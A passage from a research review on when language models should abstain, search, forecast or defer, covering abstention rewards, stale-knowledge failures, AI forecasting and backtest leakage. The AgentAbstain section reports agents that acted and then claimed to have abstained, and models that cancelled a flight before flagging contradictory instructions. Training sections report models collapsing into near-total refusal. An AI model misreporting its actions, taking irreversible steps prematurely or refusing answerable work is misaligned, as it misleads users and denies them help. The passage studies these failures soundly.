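| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

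Abstain-R1 named the missing information more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The rewards helped, since the same model with the example responses alone did so only 37% of the time. But five examples in the prompt achieved most of the improvement without any training.

Liang and colleagues state that the model preserves its performance on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but a better comparison is the last version of Abstain-R1 in the table, which was trained without unanswerable questions. Its accuracy was ten percentage points higher than the full model's, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy. The full model also declined one in five of the questions it should have answered.

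The extra reward for naming what is missing had a modest effect. Without it, the model still named what was missing on 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, probably because it had already learned to do this from the example responses. Rewards can strengthen a useful explanation only if the model sometimes writes one. A model trained only on rewards, without the example responses, abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation for only 8.5%.

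### Stopping once the gap is found

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing and then keep going. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically needed at most the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. They designed a reward called SURE that penalizes the rest:

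reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

"Correct" is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that identifies the missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains gets a reward of 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it gets 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but the researchers found that the trained models didn't do this.

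One study trained four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems, some with a necessary detail removed. On new questions, abstention recall rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%), and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler penalty on length shortened it even more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

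A reward for correctness alone also raised recall significantly and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, although the title credits efficient reasoning with the improvement in abstention. SURE's clear contribution is shorter reasoning. These experiments tested whether models can recognize when the information given isn't enough to answer a question. AbstentionBench includes questions about facts that change over time, but the overall averages don't show how the models did on those.

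### When nobody can check the answer

All the rewards so far depend on an answer key or a label. Judgments about whether evidence supports a conclusion are harder to reward because a program can't check them. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to make such judgments, using a language model to assign the rewards. The flawed claims contained errors such as ignoring people who didn't respond to a survey or mistaking a common cause for a direct effect. The model lost a point for refusing to accept a sound claim.

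In the main test, the prompt told the model to act on an analysis, without asking whether the analysis was right. The original model correctly refused 10 of 40 flawed analyses, while the trained model refused all 40 and named the flaw in each. The trained model wrongly refused 3 of 281 sound claims, compared with 25 for the original model. A control model trained on the same material, but with the claims and responses mismatched, refused 91% of the sound claims, so the training has to connect each refusal to the right flaw.

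This experiment comes closest to the situation of an assistant that has to notice, without being asked, that it lacks the evidence to proceed. But it shows little about the effect of rewards, because the model already refused all 40 flawed analyses after supervised fine-tuning, before reward-based training began. The results are also limited because language models judged them and nearly all the sound claims resembled the training data. The trained model almost never checked the numbers in an analysis, so it may have learned to recognize familiar kinds of flaw rather than to work out what the evidence supports.

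## What should a model do when the answer depends on live information?

When the answer depends on live information, a model should look it up if it has a working tool, report the value it finds with its time, and decline if it finds nothing recent enough. Otherwise it may invent a current value, present an old one as current, or deny a real event that happened after its training ended. Search tools help with all three, but systems sometimes fail to search when they should, and some models decline less often once they can search.

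### Invented values, stale values and denials

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make up answers about recent events. They chose 1,713 questions based on news reports from 2021 to 2025 and told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then found the date at which each model's accuracy dropped sharply and counted how often the model declined to answer questions about later events.

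| Model | Declined questions about later events |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% |

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 on the later questions, where a partly right answer scores 1 and a fully right one scores 2. It therefore got at most 19% of them even partly right, and gave wrong answers to at least 49%. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and the questions are about past events, not live values. But the results vary enough to show that some developers had largely solved this problem and others had not.

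Outdated answers are harder to notice because they were once right and the question often doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers requires action. The model applied older, more lenient American limits without expressing any doubt, although the EU had adopted 15 µg/dL as its limit in February 2024. The question, as they describe it, named no country, which may partly explain the model's answer.

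*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, an early test of changing facts. Its 600 questions include some whose answers never change, some whose answers change slowly or quickly, and some that rest on false premises. Its developers promised to update the answers regularly. The models of 2023 did badly on questions with fast-changing answers, and adding Google results to the prompt helped a lot. FreshQA mainly tested whether a model gives the current answer, whereas AbstentionBench's version tests whether it declines to answer.

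The best-known denials date from 3 January 2026, when American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* says that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. Perplexity's reply dated its information to late 2025, but it rejected the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

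Wired blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs (September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT). CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disagrees. When the center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the error probably came from the decision about whether to search. Companies don't run a search for every question because searches are slow and expensive. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation to answer it.

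A model that finds current reports may still fail to answer correctly. When Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro, the reply drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculative. These tests used only a few prompts, so they don't show how often chatbots deny real events.

Even without a search, a chatbot would have had no grounds for a denial. By Bayes' rule, a missing record should change the odds that an event happened as follows:

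new odds = old odds × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it didn't happen)

A model would almost certainly have a record of a famous event from well before its cutoff, so a missing record is strong evidence that the event didn't happen. If the event would have taken place after the cutoff, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. A model that can't search should therefore answer the question about Maduro by saying that its information ends in September 2024 and that it can't confirm or rule out the report.

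### Why a model can't look up its own cutoff

To reply this way, a model needs rough estimates of when its training data ends and of today's date. Neither is stored as a setting it can read, so it can only infer them from its training text or its prompt. These estimates are often wrong. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer gives. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years earlier than its developer's date.

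A model's knowledge can be older than the date its training data was collected. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they predicted the versions from 2019 best. One reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. Another is that programs for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so the training data can contain many old versions of an article alongside the new one.

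The cutoff also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021, but Pęzik and colleagues used news questions and put its cutoff at about October 2023. The model kept claiming to know financial figures until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy on them had collapsed. GPT-5, by contrast, picked the right month-end share price from four options 59% of the time but claimed to know the price only 5% of the time. Some of its correct picks may have been guesses, since chance alone gives 25%. Even so, a model's claims about its own knowledge are a poor guide to what it knows.

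The current date is a separate problem. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the present in two ways. They gave models the words "In 2021 there", varying the year, and recorded the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". They also asked models directly for the current year. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the year implied by verb tense was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. But when asked directly, the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 gave years averaging between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. They learned to answer "2023" only during supervised fine-tuning.

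Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year a model gave in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. Putting the date in the prompt is therefore usually enough for a model to state it correctly, but other parts of the model's behavior may still reflect the original date. The researchers didn't test whether this mismatch affects the model's answers to users.

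Developers can at least put the current date and the model's training cutoff in the system prompt. The gap between them can be large even for a new model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as released in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The model should therefore be cautious about the months just before and after that date.

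### Training on facts that change

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on unanswerable questions about particular periods. They used the TimeQA dataset, which supplies a passage with each question. One question was who the actress Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the question has no answer because she divorced in 1965.

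The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for some of the questions and kept the examples that reached the right answer, 2,119 for the easy version of the test and 1,045 for the hard one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these and then trained it further with GRPO. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and errors earned nothing. Following the required format earned another 0.5. The table shows how often each model's response exactly matched the expected one.

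| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after training | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | 44.1% | 37.1% |

The small model overtook GPT-4o, although o4-mini did slightly better without any special training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rewards made the small model abstain correctly more often on the easy questions, but on the hard ones it answered many more that were unanswerable.

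The reward probably contributed to this. Let u be the chance that a question has no answer, and r the chance that the model answers correctly if there is one. Abstaining earns more on average only if u > 2r(1 − u). If the model always finds an answer when one exists (r = 1), u must be more than two-thirds. The mix of training questions mattered too. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of them were unanswerable, and it abstained on every question when the researchers raised this to 50%.

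The training also made the model worse at abstaining on other questions. Before training, it abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, although it also wrongly abstained on 1,047 answerable ones. After training with rewards on the easy questions, it abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions.

Every question in TimeQA comes with a passage, so the study didn't test whether a model notices that it lacks live data. It is more relevant after a search, when the model has to check whether a page covers the time the user asked about. Labels like K2-Horizon's, which mark questions about changeable facts as ones to decline, don't teach a model to make that check.

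### Answering, searching or abstaining

A search tool adds a third option to answering and abstaining. Chow's rule extends to it easily. As before, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. Let p be the chance of being right from memory and k the cost of a search. The search finds usable evidence with probability s, and the model is then right with probability p′. The average scores are:

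- answer from memory: p − (1 − p)L
- search, and abstain if nothing turns up: s × [p′ − (1 − p′)L] − k
- abstain: 0

The next table uses invented but plausible probabilities, with L = 3 and k = 0.05.

| Question | p | s | p′ | Answer from memory | Search | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Answer |
| What is this company's share price? | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 | −2.92 | 0.78 | Search |
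| Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 0.15 | 0 | – | −2.40 | −0.05 | Abstain |

ChatGPT should have searched before denying Maduro's capture. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, a premise is false or a detail is missing. They tested each model with and without a search tool.

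Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The paper reports that the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, though the figures for the nine models without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy rose by almost 13 points, so search did much more good than harm for most models on this test.

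The harm probably comes from what searches return. People write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows, and only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. The questions in these two groups differ, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

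Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their abstention rate from 50% to 60%, and giving them examples raised it to 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

### A reward that depends on the question

Developers can also train a search agent to abstain, but the agent may learn to give up at once because writing a refusal is much easier than carrying out several searches. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which abstained on 99.9% of questions when they trained it from scratch with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and just 0.05 for abstaining.

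Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different abstention reward for each question. They first estimate p, the chance that a version of the model trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The base reward for abstaining is:

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The researchers call γ the "courage" factor. At γ = 1, abstaining earns a reward of 0.95 on the hardest questions and 0.1 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.2, these rewards fall to 0.45 and 0.02. Answering earns p on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, so abstaining earns more when p is below 50% at γ = 1 and below about 25% at γ = 0.2.

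During training, the method then adjusts the reward for abstaining by comparing how often the model abstains in each batch with the rate that the base rewards imply. The reward drops, to as low as −1, if the model abstains too often and rises, up to 1, if it abstains too rarely.

The results below are averages over three sets of questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. The model had already learned to search from 5,000 examples, which prevented the collapse. The last column is calculated from the other two.

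| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but its rate of right answers was four points higher. This gain is modest, and it may matter more that AWA-RL also avoided the collapse when training started from scratch.

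The method has a weakness with live information because it estimates p for each question, and that estimate doesn't change when a tool breaks. If the model finds share prices 98% of the time, the base reward for abstaining at γ = 0.2 is 0.004. When a search fails, the model therefore earns almost no more for admitting it than for making up a price.

### Agents that should stop

Mistakes do more harm when a model acts on the information. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act only when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 document, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an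 agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, passing 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, though newer models have since appeared. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and abstained in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

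Two of the eight categories are especially relevant to live information. On average, the models passed 56% of pairs when a necessary tool failed but only 28% when sources conflicted, the lowest score of any category. Conflicting values are harder to notice than an error message because each one looks like a good answer. Across the three categories where the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already received a tool result that revealed it.

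In 2.6% of the tasks where agents should have abstained, they acted and then claimed to have abstained. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. An agent should therefore check everything an action depends on before taking any step it can't undo.

### One share price in four situations

Suppose a user asks on a December morning for the current price of a company's shares, and the model's training data ends in June.

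A model without tools that is asked for a share price can give at best an old one. A share price that typically moves by 30% in a year moves by about 21% in six months, because the typical move grows roughly with the square root of time. The company may also have split its shares, which would make the old price wrong by a factor of two or more. A sound reply is that the model can't see live prices and that the user can find this one on the exchange's website or through a broker. If the model is fairly sure of an old price, it can add that price with its date, for example that the shares traded at around $120 in June.

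If the model's search fails, it still doesn't have the current price. It can try again, perhaps with another source. If that fails too, it should reply that it tried to look up the price and couldn't. It shouldn't substitute the June price or a figure from an article about last month's results.

A search may return two prices for a stock, such as $142.10 and $138.60. The model should first check whether they conflict, since one may be yesterday's closing price, or the price on another exchange or in another currency. If the times show that $142.10 is more recent, the model can give that price. If neither page shows a time, the model should give both prices and say it can't tell which is current. This is enough for a user who wants a rough idea of the price. But if the user has told an agent to sell above $140, the agent should ask before selling, because the two prices lead to opposite decisions.

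In the last case, the search returns a price from the exchange with a time next to it. The model should answer that the shares were at $142.10 at 10:15 this morning, New York time, and name the source. If the prices are marked as delayed by 15 minutes, the model should mention that too. A general warning that the model has no access to live data would be false here, and declining to answer would be over-refusal.

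## Are questions about the future unanswerable?

Nobody knows how a future event will turn out, so a model that states the outcome as fact is guessing. But a model can often estimate how likely the outcome is, and in 2026 the best AI systems did this about as accurately as the best human forecasters. For most events in the coming weeks or months, a probability is therefore a better answer than a refusal. A probability is a poor answer when there is little evidence to base it on, as with many events that are far off or unprecedented.

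### An unknown outcome can have a known chance

In Known-Unknown Questions, Amayuelas and colleagues say a model should express uncertainty when asked about the future, as in "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" Forecasting researchers also ask models about the future, but they expect a number in response. Typical questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

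Amayuelas and colleagues don't want a model to claim that it knows the outcome, while forecasters want it to estimate a chance. A reply that gives a probability without claiming to know the outcome can satisfy both. Another example in the dataset paper is a question about the year of the next financial crisis. If a crisis has an 8% chance of starting in any given year, the most likely single year is the next one, but a model that named it would be wrong 92% of the time. The chance of a crisis within five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, which a pension fund could use in planning.

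Since abstention includes stating doubt, a model that replies "34% within five years" abstains from naming the year but still estimates the risk. The phrase-matching program that Amayuelas and colleagues used for automatic scoring might count such a bare percentage as a failure to express uncertainty.

Good probabilities have to be calibrated, which is a property of a set of forecasts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that even under perfect calibration, about 30% of the events given a 70% chance don't happen. Good probabilities also have to be based on the available evidence. A forecaster who gave an 8% chance of a crash every year might be perfectly calibrated and still ignore every warning sign.

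### The Brier score

Yes-or-no forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is also part of the RLCR reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − s)², where s is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

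Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states s. The expected score is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the second is zero only if s = p. Honesty therefore gives the lowest, and so best, expected score. Stating a 70% belief as either 90% or 50% adds 0.04 to the expected score.

For a worked example, suppose it snows in Oslo on 30% of December days, and a user asks every evening whether it will snow tomorrow. A model with access to weather data can tell the days apart. On a third of them it correctly puts the chance at 80%, and on the others at 5%. (These figures are invented.)

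| Reply | Stated probability of snow | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | None | None, or 0.25 if counted as 50% |
| Confident guess that it won't snow | 0% | 0.30 |
| Base rate | 30% every day | 0.21 |
| Informed forecast | 80% or 5% | 0.085 |

The confident guess is right on 70% of days but scores worse than always forecasting 50%, because each error carries a full one-point penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, splits a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. The base-rate forecast has an information gap of 0.125 because it lacks the weather data. The confident guess has the same information gap, plus a reporting gap of 0.09 because it reports 0% instead of 30%.

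One day's result is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the informed model states an 80% chance of snow and none falls, it scores 0.64 that day, while the confident guess scores a perfect 0.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters have improved very quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, also reports that in late August a bot led the summer edition and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

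Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and ten bots answer the same questions and each team's forecasts are combined. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a 20-point lead means giving the actual outcome roughly 22% more probability, such as 61% instead of 50%.

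Only the best bots tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains its index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8 and a language model without special tuning just over 61. Even superforecasters therefore score closer to always saying 50% than to perfect foresight.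 By Harford's description, a score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. These questions require more judgment about one-off events than database questions do, though market prices are public and a system can do fairly well by staying close to them. Parity came sooner than the institute expected in its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

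The comparison is weak on the human side because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation that it admits gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against this fixed baseline. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, which is better evidence because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

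Most users don't have a specialized forecasting system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized ones. Training a general model to refuse all questions about the future would remove a useful skill.

### Training a model to forecast

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models to forecast events that had already happened but that the models mostly hadn't learned about. One language model read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions from each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another removed bad questions and rewrote those that revealed the answer, leaving about 52,000. More than 40% of the selected questions had contained the answer word for word before the rewriting,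 and training on unedited questions made the model worse at forecasting.

The model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. The researchers first tried the RLCR reward. If the model reports its chance of being right accurately, its average reward is the square of that chance. With this reward, the model replied "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, and "Unknown" with zero confidence gets 0, so the model has almost no incentive to look for a better guess. When the researchers added a full point for a correct answer, the average reward for the same guess rose to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of replies. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score did not get worse.

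Under the labels in Known-Unknown Questions, those "Unknown" replies would count as successes, but here they were mostly missed chances to make a guess and state low confidence in it.

The final model, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, although some larger models named the right outcome more often. Its calibration also improved on ordinary factual and science questions. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this calibration to abstain, by replacing any answer with a confidence below 10% with "I do not know". Training a model to forecast could therefore help it decline other questions, whereas it is not obvious that training it to refuse all questions about the future would.

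Later work also trains models to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web and read pages while it forecast more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The model finished ahead of four frontier models, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions was tiny (0.254 against 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score).

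The choice of score matters in practice, even among scores that all reward honesty in theory. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five such scores as rewards for GPT-OSS-120b. The model trained on the Brier score was best at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the one trained on a logarithmic score was the best calibrated. Calibration may be more important for a model that reports probabilities to users.

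### When a test leaks the answer

Waiting for events takes time, so researchers often use backtests, which ask a model to use only earlier information to predict something that has already happened. Any later information that reaches the model inflates its score.

Some leakage comes from the model's own training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as a blend of the outcome, with weight w, and the forecast the model would make without leakage. Leakage then multiplies the Brier score, where lower is better, by (1 − w)². Suppose a model without leakage would give 40% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. With w = 0.5, it gives 70% and scores 0.09. This is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would produce, so even a vague memory of the outcome can make a model look much better at forecasting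 than it is.

The standard check compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison for five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did suspiciously better on the older questions, although none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. This happens because models have more information about the world as it was near their cutoff. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with one that has an earlier cutoff.

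Search tools also leak later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Forecasts made with leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always predicting 50%. Forecasts made with the pages that leaked most scored 0.10. The questions differ from ForecastBench's, but a leak of that size could make a nearly useless forecaster appear as accurate as a superforecaster.

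Telling the model to ignore anything it knows from after the date doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably judge when their knowledge dates from, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The ranking of search results can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. That article was relevant only because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

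Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly news archives, stopping a month before each event, and Afifi and colleagues filtered what their model could read. Both are still backtests, so their results deserve somewhat less trust than those from Metaculus and ForecastBench, where the outcomes didn't exist when the forecasters answered.

### What forecasting can't reach

In a fair lottery that draws six numbers from 49, every combination has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being drawn. A model can state this probability exactly, and neither skill nor evidence will improve on it. If a user asks for next week's winning numbers, the model can answer honestly by giving the odds.

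Chaotic systems such as the weather are predictable for a while, but small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log₂10 days, or less than a week. A better forecasting model can get closer to this limit but can't remove it. For snow in Oslo on a particular day next December, the best available answer is about the base rate of 30%, and a language model should give that figure and explain why it can't be much more precise.

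Distant events are even harder to predict because it's often unclear what to compare them with. Any one of the thousands of listed companies has a very small chance of being the best performer over ten years, and the eventual winner may not be listed yet, so Amayuelas and colleagues were right to want a model to decline to name it. Next quarter's earnings are easier to predict because past quarters provide plenty of similar cases and a recent starting point. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that an AI system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50.

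Expert forecasters can also go wrong when the pace of change shifts. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Scientific American and Williams have since reported solutions found with AI to two of these problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. One miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but by Alexander's account forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

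Forecasts of what would happen under different policies can also be accurate without showing what those policies would cause. If a model predicts that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election, it could be right because a bad economy helps them win, and the forecast would then be no guide to how to vote. Alexander also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may do better, and the institute is preparing another test.

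### Choosing a reply

These results suggest the following rules.

| Situation | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear yes-or-no event with similar past cases or current evidence | A probability and its main reason | Whether it will snow tomorrow |
| Unknown quantity | A range and the chance that it contains the result | Tesla's deliveries next quarter |
| Outcome depends on a decision that nobody has made yet | A forecast for each possible decision | Mortgage rates if the central bank does or doesn't cut |
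| Sensible starting points give very different chances | A refusal to pick, with the reason | The best stock over ten years |

The evidence is strongest for probabilities. Ranges also have some support. In the spring Metaculus comparison, the bot team slightly outscored the professionals on numeric questions, though there were only 21. Separate forecasts for each decision have the least support, so a model should give them more tentatively and avoid suggesting that the decision causes the difference between them.

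For the last row, a model could estimate the chance from two or three sets of past cases. If one gives 1% and another 40%, a single figure in between would hide how little anyone knows. But the spread matters only if it affects what the user would do. Someone who would buy insurance whether the chance is 1% or 40% can use the range as it is.

A serious objection is that a number makes a forecast seem more authoritative than it is. "73%" looks like a measurement, and a user may read it as "yes". A language model can produce a figure as easily for which stock will do best in 2036 as for whether it will snow tomorrow. Harford raises the related worries that predictions can be attempts to shape the future, and that people who get a forecast at the push of a button miss out on the thinking that would have produced it. These arguments aren't evidence of how often users are actually misled.

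The objection is strongest where a model has no track record, as with the ten-year stock question. Elsewhere, vague wording and refusal are usually worse. "It's likely" can mean anything from 55% to 95%, so nobody can check afterwards whether it was right, even though it sounds more modest than "70%". A refusal leaves the user with their own guess or someone else's confident one. A model can reduce the risk by rounding its forecast, giving the base rate next to it, and explaining that a 70% chance means about three in ten such events don't happen. It should also mention when forecasts of that kind have a poor record, as those about AI progress do.

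## When should a model defer to a professional?

A model should defer to a professional when the user needs something it can't supply, such as a physical examination or a decision that the law reserves for a licensed person. Its own lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to defer than it was in 2024, because AI systems now beat general physicians on hard written cases. But in tests that ran until April 2026, leading models still often gave firm medical answers when they didn't have enough information.

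### Knowledge, evidence and authority

A model may be unable to answer a question that "needs professional expertise" because it lacks the knowledge, the evidence about the particular case, or the authority to decide. Authority here means having a license and being accountable for the result.

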